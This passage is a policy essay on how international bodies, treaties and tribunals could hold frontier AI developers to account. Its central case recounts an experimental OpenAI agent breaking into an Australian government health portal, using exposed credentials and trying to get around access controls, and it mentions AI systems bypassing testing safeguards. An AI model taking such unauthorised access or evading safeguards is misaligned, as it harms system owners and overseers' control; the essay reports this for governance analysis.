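Trager and colleagues borrowed from three existing bodies, all of which set rules that states then enforce. The bodies have had rather different results.

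The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries have to recognise each other's safety certificates only if the certificates meet the agency's standards. In June 2015 the agency publicly flagged serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision. That December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new American routes. The agency removed its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025. Flying has become much safer since the audits began, although better aircraft and training also contributed.

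The International Maritime Organization has had more trouble. It sets rules for ships, but the state where a ship is registered has to enforce them. Shipowners can choose where to register, and some pick a state that supervises them badly. Port inspectors partly make up for this because they can board a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe, even if its home state never joined the relevant convention. Owners can still evade the system, as some do by using tankers with false or obscure flags to carry sanctioned oil. A developer might similarly move to a lenient state to avoid strict supervision, and Trager and colleagues' import ban would serve the same purpose as port inspections.

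The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, operates without a treaty. It issues recommendations against money laundering, its members assess one another, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with suspicion. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that being on the milder "grey list" reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. The threat of being listed has led countries to change their laws. In 2022 the Task Force reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many were much worse at using them. An AI body could have the same problem if states copied a model law but gave the regulator no staff.

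Much of the pressure to comply with aviation and money-laundering standards comes from the United States, because airlines want to fly there and banks need dollars. This does not carry over to AI, because the United States is also home to most frontier developers. If it stayed out of the AI organisation, the members would have to enforce the rules against the country that did most to enforce the aviation and money-laundering standards.

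### What certification would do with a court ruling

If a court in a certified state dismissed a regulator's case against a developer, the ruling would stand. It would not normally affect the state's certificate, because the organisation would assess the state's whole system rather than one case. A ruling that exposed a gap in the law could affect it, however. If judges held that the regulator had no power to stop a dangerous release, the state would fall short of the standard until its legislature changed the law. The trade limits would then apply to every developer in the state, including those that had complied, much as Thai airlines suffered for their regulator's failings.

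The most damaging objection is that the United States and China could refuse to join. Trager and colleagues reply that the threat of losing access to other markets gives every state a reason to take part. This argument is convincing for a country that wants to export AI products and has to import its chips, but much less so for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and supply many of the models that members would have to give up.

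Tracing the AI used to make a product is also difficult. A customs officer cannot tell whether engineers designed a car with help from a model trained in an uncertified state. Members could start with chips and direct access to models, which are easier to track, and leave ordinary goods until later.

Trade law looks like a smaller obstacle. The United States ran a similar scheme for shrimp, certifying countries whose fishing fleets protected sea turtles and banning shrimp from the rest. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body objected to how the United States applied the ban, partly because US officials had negotiated seriously with only some countries. The Appellate Body accepted a more flexible version in 2001. Members of an AI scheme could probably defend a ban on goods if they applied it even-handedly. But access to a model over the internet is a service, which falls under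 a different agreement with different exceptions.

### An inspection agency

Other proposals would give an international body, or a group of states, a more direct role. They differ in whom they would bind and what they could do to someone who broke the rules:

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | States | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| Inspection agency | States, which must let inspectors into companies' sites | A report to the UN Security Council |
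| Conditional treaty | States, which must make developers submit to audits | A pause in development |
| Market-access coalition | Companies that sell in member countries | Exclusion from those markets |

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre has compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check the declarations on site. An AI agency could similarly check how many specialised chips a data centre holds and what a developer is training on them.

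The IAEA cannot punish a state on its own. Its board reports breaches to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto sanctions. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council first imposed sanctions on the country that December. An AI developer could release several models during a similar ten-month delay.

A national judgment in a developer's favour would not bind the inspectors, who would be checking whether the state was complying with the treaty. National courts could still block an inspection. Under the American law on the IAEA's additional inspections, the owner of a site can refuse entry unless the government obtains a warrant. If AI inspections worked the same way and a judge refused a warrant, the developer could lawfully keep the inspectors out, but the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

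The nuclear comparison is weakest on inspecting the leading powers. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose. An AI agency would be of little use unless it could inspect the countries leading in AI development. Supporters can point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors watch the gates of missile factories, as evidence that rival powers will accept intrusive checks if each badly wants to check the other. But that treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating, and it covered objects that are hard to hide. The chips for a large training run are also hard to hide, but a finished model is a computer file, and no inspector can be sure that nobody has copied it.

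Some developers say they want this kind of oversight, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. At the UN in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

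### A treaty that applies above a threshold

A treaty could impose duties only on developers whose models pass a set threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals, notes that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Under this treaty, if a developer wanted to train a model using more than a certain amount of computation, auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

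Computation is a rough measure of what a model can do, but a regulator can estimate it before training starts, whereas a dangerous ability may show up only afterwards. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, describes a looser version in which countries make and regularly update national commitments, as they do under the 2015 climate agreement. These would be backed by thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports and verification.

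A developer that had to pause a training run worth billions would very probably sue in its home state. If the court lifted the pause, the state would be in breach of the treaty, because international law does not let a state use its own law to excuse a breach. The developer could still continue training. A similar conflict arose in the case of José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review the convictions of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. In 2008 the US Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United States under international law, but held that American courts could not enforce it without legislation from Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August. For an AI treaty, Congress would have to pass a law making the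 institutes' orders binding on developers, and even then a court could strike the law down.

Critics object that thresholds go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. The treaty's members could lower it, but that would catch more and more harmless models. They could instead test for dangerous abilities, if they could agree on what counts as failing. Governments have hardly tried to agree on this so far. Most of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected name a type of test but give no pass mark. Tests of how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which matter most for biological weapons, appear in only two of the 136 provisions.

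Few countries seem ready to run the audits, either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several countries, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conditional treaty could begin with the few institutes that already test frontier models, but some of the most experienced, such as Britain's, would first need legal powers.

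### Making market access depend on tests

Countries without frontier developers could also act on their own. A group of them could agree to ban the sale of any frontier model in their countries until independent experts have tested the model and audited its developer. The members could accept each other's results, as the development banks accept each other's debarments, so a developer that failed in one country would be shut out of all of them.

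No global body over frontier AI developers exists yet. Japan applies a small version of the idea to its own purchases. Under a 2026 guideline, a company that supplies generative AI to the Japanese government has to meet testing requirements before release, and the government checks the system again after a major update. The guideline binds only companies that want government contracts.

This design holds up best when a developer wins a case in its home country, because a judgment in California would not stop Canada or Kenya from banning sales on their own territory. Rulings by the members' own courts are a greater risk. If an Australian judge annulled Australia's ban, the developer could sell there while the other members kept their bans. The developer would therefore have a strong incentive to sue first in the member country whose courts were most likely to rule in its favour.

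The strongest case against the idea comes from Anton Leicht, the critic of the EU's approach. According to Schwab and colleagues, he thinks that using these countries' domestic rules to constrain frontier development was never very effective and is now counterproductive. The countries depend on models built elsewhere, so a ban might hurt their businesses more than the developer. He also doubts that any international instrument can bind an American government set on keeping control of its AI industry. He would focus instead on how people use the models. Schwab and colleagues partly agree. They do not expect such countries to write treaties that constrain the leading developers, but think these countries can build the practical mechanisms that any agreement would need.

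Both sides have a point, because a developer's response would depend largely on what the group demands. A developer would probably accept an audit costing a few million dollars if that let it keep its customers in twenty countries. It would be more likely to leave those countries, or to ask Washington for help, if the group told it to hold back its best model for a year.

### An international AI tribunal

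Some proposals include a court. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, would set up a new treaty organisation and an International AI Tribunal to hear disputes under the treaty. Anyone designing such a tribunal would have to decide whether companies could appear before it and whether its judgments would override those of national courts.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber in Hamburg could serve as a model for an AI tribunal. Companies that want to mine the deep seabed beyond any country's waters need a contract with the International Seabed Authority, a body created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The chamber can hear disputes between the Authority and a mining company, as well as disputes between states. Under the convention, member states must enforce the chamber's decisions as if their own highest court had made them, so they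 could not refuse because a lower court had ruled for the company. An AI tribunal with the same rule would come closer than any existing international court to settling a developer's case in every member state at once.

The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In April 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had spent years working with the International Seabed Authority, applied to the US government for permission to mine the international seabed under American law instead. American AI developers could similarly rely on American law if the United States did not accept the tribunal.

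### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, at the UN in New York, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The text refers to capable AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). This wording commits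 nobody to much. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call does not create an agency, define the thresholds or require any tests, so governments would have to negotiate all of these.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the Call at its launch, according to a Finnish-language announcement by the President of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The United States, China, Britain and France, four of the Security Council's five permanent members, were not among the supporting countries.

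Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the leaders' focus on a global agreement, which he said would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argued that the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right about the delay, and nothing in the Call prevents governments from enforcing existing laws while they negotiate. But those laws mostly apply after someone has done harm, and their use against American developers depends heavily on American prosecutors.

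Two days later, the absent powers explained their positions at a Security Council meeting on AI that France had convened. Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asking governments for safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it through a new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forcing countries to take sides and said each should be free to choose its own AI technology. Britain was more sympathetic, despite its absence from the Call, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

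China has proposed a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which recommends a global system centred on the UN. China therefore seems to object to a body led by Western states, not to international institutions as such.

On 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies meeting in Paris pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit hosted by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within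 a year*, 2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he saw the summit as a way to strengthen national approaches without assuming that one model would suit every country.

A vote in New York that same week showed how hard this will be. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, reports 42. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and, according to Sputnik, opposes letting a few countries and corporations monopolise AI. The United States and the European Union objected, even though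 von der Leyen had signed a call for a new international institution two months before. The draft was due to go to the full General Assembly in December, but its adoption there would not bind any state.

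## Which of these structures could reach a frontier developer

No global body can yet give orders to a frontier developer. The answers below to the questions asked earlier about Swiftair's trial in Paris show how far six existing bodies would get.

| Body | Source of its power | Weight of a national verdict | Standard of proof | Main sanctions | Who carries them out | Who can review them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
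| European Commission | EU treaties and laws | Not binding, but an acquittal in the EU can bar a second fine | Precise and consistent evidence; doubts favour the company | Fines; withdrawal from the EU market | The Commission, with national courts if it has to seize assets | EU courts |
| World Bank | Contracts | Not binding | More likely than not | Debarment | The Bank and four partner banks | Nobody outside the Bank |
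| Sport (doping cases) | Contracts, through federations | Not binding | Comfortable satisfaction | Ban from competition | Federations and event organisers | A Swiss court on narrow grounds; courts in the EU on public policy |
| International Criminal Court | Treaty, or a Security Council referral | A final verdict bars a second trial unless the first was a sham | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison | States, which make the arrests and provide the prisons | The court's own Appeals Chamber |
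| UN Security Council | UN Charter | Not binding | No fixed standard for a listing; a "reasonable and credible basis" to stay on the al-Qaeda list | Asset freeze; travel ban | All UN members | An Ombudsperson for one list; some courts review how states apply it |
| European Court of Human Rights | Treaty | The court examines it but cannot annul it | Formally beyond reasonable doubt, applied flexibly | Judgment against a state, sometimes with compensation | The state concerned | The Grand Chamber, in exceptional cases |

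### Control over something the company needs

None of the six can quash a state court's judgment. They reach different results because they apply different rules or judge a different party.

These structures differ most in how they enforce sanctions. The Commission controls access to a market, the World Bank controls contracts, and sports federations control entry to competitions. Each can impose its main sanction by refusing access, as the Bank did with SNC-Lavalin. The other three structures need a state to act. Libya never handed over Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, so the International Criminal Court never tried him, and Caroline von Hannover got better protection only once German judges changed their test.

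Denying a company access to a market or to contracts works only if the company wants that access. Clearview had no European customers to lose, so it could ignore four European regulators. A developer that earns its money from subscriptions and business customers would be hurt by losing access to the European market, but hardly by a World Bank debarment.

Of these bodies, the International Criminal Court defers most to national verdicts, even though it can send people to prison. The Bank can only withhold contracts, and it does not have to defer at all. This arrangement is sensible because the reason to spare someone a second trial is stronger when the sanction is more like punishment.

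### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then got the portal's server to carry out instructions sent through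 the public interface, without an account or password. It read internal files and settings and wrote a test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Albanese announced it on 24 September. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

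The prime minister's department (PM&C) led a rapid review, and its *Terms of Reference* required it to consider, among other things, whether current offences and penalties were sufficient. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the report, so nobody outside government knows what the review found about OpenAI's conduct. One recommendation, quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, was to consider a new offence for a company whose model "engages in harmful conduct" if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This suggests that the reviewers doubted the existing offences were sufficient, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke no law.

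The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, so no court or prosecutor has cleared OpenAI. The Associated Press said it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law (*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, Boston 25 News). Australia's criminal code forbids unauthorised access to restricted data and can apply to an act committed abroad if the result occurs in Australia. But prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August. Under the code, a prosecutor could prove the company's intention by showing that its culture had tolerated such behaviour, but that would be difficult.

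OpenAI also seems to have had no clear legal duty to report the breach. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

### If an American court dismissed every claim

Suppose the Australian government sued OpenAI in California and a federal judge dismissed every claim on the merits, because the main American computer-crime statute requires intentional access and nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to enter the portal.

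If an American court dismissed Australia's lawsuit, an Australian court would probably refuse to let the government bring the same civil claim again, since the parties would be the same and the judgment would be final. The dismissal would not bar a criminal charge. Prosecutors would still have to prove intention, however, and the new offence could not apply to anything that happened before it existed.

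**The European Commission** would have the best chance of acting, though not on the harm in Australia. The AI Act generally does not cover testing or developing a model before it goes on the market, and this model was for internal use. The breach also falls well short of the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

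But OpenAI sells other models in Europe. If they share training methods or safeguards with the experimental one, the Commission could use Article 91 to ask how OpenAI keeps them under control, and could then evaluate the models itself. It could use OpenAI's statement as evidence, along with logs it obtained from the company. If the Commission found a breach of the Act's systemic-risk duties, it could fine OpenAI or ask it to restrict a model in Europe. The American judgment would not prevent this, but the Commission could not award Australia anything.

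**The World Bank** could act only if OpenAI took part in a project it finances. Even then, breaking into a computer is not corruption, fraud, coercion or collusion, so the closest ground for action would be a false statement in a bid. If a developer lied to a borrowing government in its bid by saying that its agents had never entered an outside system without permission, the Bank could treat that as fraud, and the bid would be the main evidence. The Bank could then exclude the developer from its projects, and the four regional banks would normally do the same.

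**The Court of Arbitration for Sport** has no power over OpenAI, because OpenAI has never agreed to its jurisdiction. But a similar tribunal for AI would suit these facts well. If a developer had accepted a rule like the one on positive doping tests, the server logs would prove that its agent had got in, and the developer would have to show that it had taken proper precautions. The question on which the American lawsuit failed would affect only the length of the ban.

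**The International Criminal Court** would have to reject the case for lack of jurisdiction. Australia is a member, so the court can try crimes committed there, but it cannot try companies, and breaking into a statistics portal is not one of the four crimes it covers. The American ruling would be irrelevant because a civil dismissal is not a trial for a crime.

**The Security Council** could in theory freeze OpenAI's assets in every UN member state without evidence that would satisfy a court, but it would first have to decide that the incident threatened international peace. That is far-fetched for a breach that Australia's deputy prime minister called "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The United States could also veto the resolution.

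**The European Court of Human Rights** could not hear a complaint against Australia or the United States, because neither is a party to the Convention. If an agent had opened patients' files in a German hospital, a patient could complain that Germany had failed to protect them, but only after going through the German courts. The court set a useful precedent in 2008, when it held Finland responsible for failing to protect the medical records of a nurse with HIV and ordered it to pay her compensation. She suspected that colleagues at a public hospital had read her records, and the hospital's system could not show who had looked at them. In the German example, the court would rely largely on the national case file, and Germany, not the developer, would pay any compensation. It is hard to see who could claim that access to aggregate statistics like those on the Medicare portal had harmed their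 private life.

Only the European Commission could act directly against OpenAI today, and it would do so to protect Europeans. Australia is planning a similar power. Its new standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country and would carry financial penalties, the Associated Press reports.

### What a home state can do

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models for all users for 18 days after a directive from the US government. None of the six bodies has had such an effect on a frontier developer. When OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy in 2023, it kept serving users elsewhere.

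The American government did not need a treaty or a foreign court to affect customers abroad. Anthropic has most of its staff and assets in the United States and cannot leave the country as easily as it can leave a foreign market. When the company switched the models off, a customer in Sydney also lost access, regardless of the Australian government's position.

The US government could not use this power on a Chinese developer, and it cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. Nothing obliges it to use the power on behalf of Australians. It could also use the power to protect developers, for instance by forbidding them to give their model weights to foreign inspectors. An AI body that the United States opposed would therefore have to rely on something that developers need from other countries, and its members would have to endure American retaliation.

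### Getting developers to sign

An AI standards body could copy the chain of contracts that binds athletes. Developers would have to accept a code and a tribunal to get something they need.

The most obvious way to reach a frontier developer is through its computing power. A cloud company could require any customer training a very large model to accept the code, and refuse capacity to any customer the tribunal had suspended. The suspension could cover only new training runs, so that millions of chatbot users would not lose service. But Google and xAI have their own data centres, and the largest cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers they would be policing. These cloud companies are also American, so a US court or agency could order them to keep serving a suspended developer. And if they all agreed to refuse customers who had not signed the code, a competition authority might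 treat the agreement as an illegal boycott unless a law required it.

Developers also need new chips every few years, so withholding the next order would work much like barring an athlete from next season. American companies design most of these chips, but TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Neither sells mainly to developers, so the condition would have to pass from ASML to TSMC, then to the chip designer, and then to the developer. That chain is no longer than the one that bound Dodô, but using it would be far more controversial because the Dutch and Taiwanese governments would be putting pressure on their most important ally.

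Government purchasing is easier, because a customer can choose its suppliers. Australia could already put the code into its own contracts. If several governments used the same clause and recognised each other's exclusions, they would have roughly the system the development banks have now.

Insurers could help enforce standards if the law made developers buy insurance. Under a 1992 treaty, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must be insured against pollution, and victims can sue the insurer directly, which gives the insurer good reason to check the ship. Without such a law, a rich developer can carry the risk itself.

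Government purchasing is probably the best place to start, because it does not depend on American cloud companies. Under any contract, someone must also be able to bring a case. Australia, for example, would not be a party to an agreement between OpenAI and a cloud provider. The code would therefore need to let injured states complain, or create an independent agency that can bring cases itself, as the World Anti-Doping Agency does.

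### A rule precise enough to judge

The Australian government is considering a duty to identify and manage serious risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A duty this general is reasonable when a regulator will explain it in more detail. But a tribunal that could cut off a company's computing power would need a more exact rule, such as one that forbids a developer's agent to enter an outside computer system without permission.

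Even this rule would leave difficult cases. OpenAI's agents visited four Australian services in June, and its account of them, as reproduced by IT-Online, shows how much the facts can vary:

- On the Medicare portal, the agent made a server run its commands.
- At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of that information should have been accessible.
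- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a public mapping tool itself supplied the credentials the model used, and the system returned internal logs and settings.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get around access controls and failed. What they did download seems to have been public.

The first is a clear breach of the rule. The second resembles using a key that someone left in the door, and the third may be no breach at all. The fourth depends on whether a failed attempt counts. When the government first announced the incident, the deputy prime minister described the agents' contact with the other three services as apparently "entirely normal". A tribunal could reasonably disagree about at least one of them, so the code would have to define permission and entry.

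Reporting duties are easier to write. The GDPR usually requires a company to report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning about it. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report. A code could set a similar deadline and require states to name an office that is always staffed, since the email went unread for a day and a half.

### Who holds the evidence

Australia's own systems missed the breach, and the government learned of it from OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government wanted to know why its systems had missed it. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which an outsider could hardly have done without the company's help.

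OpenAI's account also changed. In its email of 10 September, the company said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, it had published an account that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, and nothing shows that it meant the email to mislead. Still, a tribunal that had relied on the email would have got an important fact wrong.

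Anti-doping authorities avoid this problem by sealing each athlete's sample in two bottles and sending both to an accredited laboratory, so that the athlete can have the second one checked. Developers could similarly be required to store tamper-proof logs of what their agents do on the internet with an independent custodian, who would release them only in a dispute. Storing everything the model computed would be expensive and would attract thieves, but a record of its connections to outside systems would be much smaller.

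States would have to share evidence too. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason for not publishing the full review. A developer accused based on a secret report would be in the same position as Yassin Kadi when he was on the UN's list. The tribunal should be able to appoint security-cleared lawyers to see such material for the developer, and should refuse to rely on anything that neither the developer nor its lawyers can see.

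### An outside court

If developers could not get chips without signing, they would have little more choice than a speed skater has. European judges would very likely insist on an independent tribunal and proper review by a state court, as they have in sport.

The tribunal would need a legal seat, because the courts at the seat decide challenges to its awards. A seat in California would reassure American developers but would give the final decision to judges in their home state. Switzerland or Singapore would be more neutral. After the *Seraing* judgment, courts in the EU may also want to check an award themselves.

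Neither the developers nor their suppliers should appoint most of the arbitrators. Funding is a harder problem. The companies could pay a fixed levy, so that a developer that lost a case could not cut the tribunal's budget. But if the industry provided all the money, the tribunal would still face the kind of complaint Pechstein made about sports bodies' influence over CAS.

Reviews must also be quick, or a suspended model may be obsolete before the appeal ends. Delay also puts the public at risk if the developer keeps running a dangerous model in the meantime. A single judge could decide within days whether to suspend a sanction until the full review, provided the code also set a deadline for that review.

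### When to disregard a national ruling

The tribunal would still have to decide what to do with a ruling like the hypothetical one from California.

One good reason to defer to an American court is that it can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents and question its engineers under oath, which a tribunal based on contracts usually cannot do as well. Deference also provides finality, so that a developer does not have to win the same case repeatedly. Suppose that ten bodies each had a 5% chance of wrongly finding against an innocent developer, and that their mistakes were independent. The chance of at least one wrong finding would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The real figure would be lower, because the bodies would see much of the same evidence and so tend to make the same mistakes, but it would still be higher than the 5% risk from a single body.

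But a home court applies its own country's law, and Australians had no say in what American law requires of an AI developer. If that law has a gap, even an honest American judge has to dismiss the claim. The home government may also want to protect a company it considers strategically important. Strict deference to home courts would then let the most lenient country set the standard for everyone.

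The International Criminal Court's test, which is whether a trial was meant to shield the accused, would not solve this because the hypothetical Californian ruling is not a sham. A tribunal that had to call the ruling a sham before acting would either never act or insult the judges of the country whose cooperation it most needed.

The tribunal would do better to defer to national courts on the facts but not on the rule. It would accept what a court had established after a contested hearing unless there was significant new evidence or clear proof that the proceedings were not genuine, and would apply its own code to those facts. It would accept the American finding that nobody at OpenAI intended the breach, but could still find a violation if the code did not require intention. If the American court had found instead that the agent never got into the portal, the case should normally end there.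 The tribunal would give no weight to a national court's ruling that it had no jurisdiction.

Facts and rules are not always easy to separate. If an American judge decided that an exposed access key amounts to permission, that would be partly a finding about how the Victorian system was set up and partly a view of what "permission" means. The tribunal should accept the judge's description of the system and decide the meaning for itself. Developers would complain, with some justification, that this lets the tribunal ignore most rulings it dislikes. The outside court is the main safeguard against that, which is a reason to let it check both whether the tribunal really accepted the national court's findings and whether the tribunal's procedure was fair.

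The tribunal would also have to respect the limits of its power. If a judge in California ordered an American cloud company to keep serving OpenAI, the company would obey the judge rather than the tribunal, however well the tribunal had reasoned. Governments outside the United States could still refuse to buy from OpenAI, because the judge could not order them to buy.
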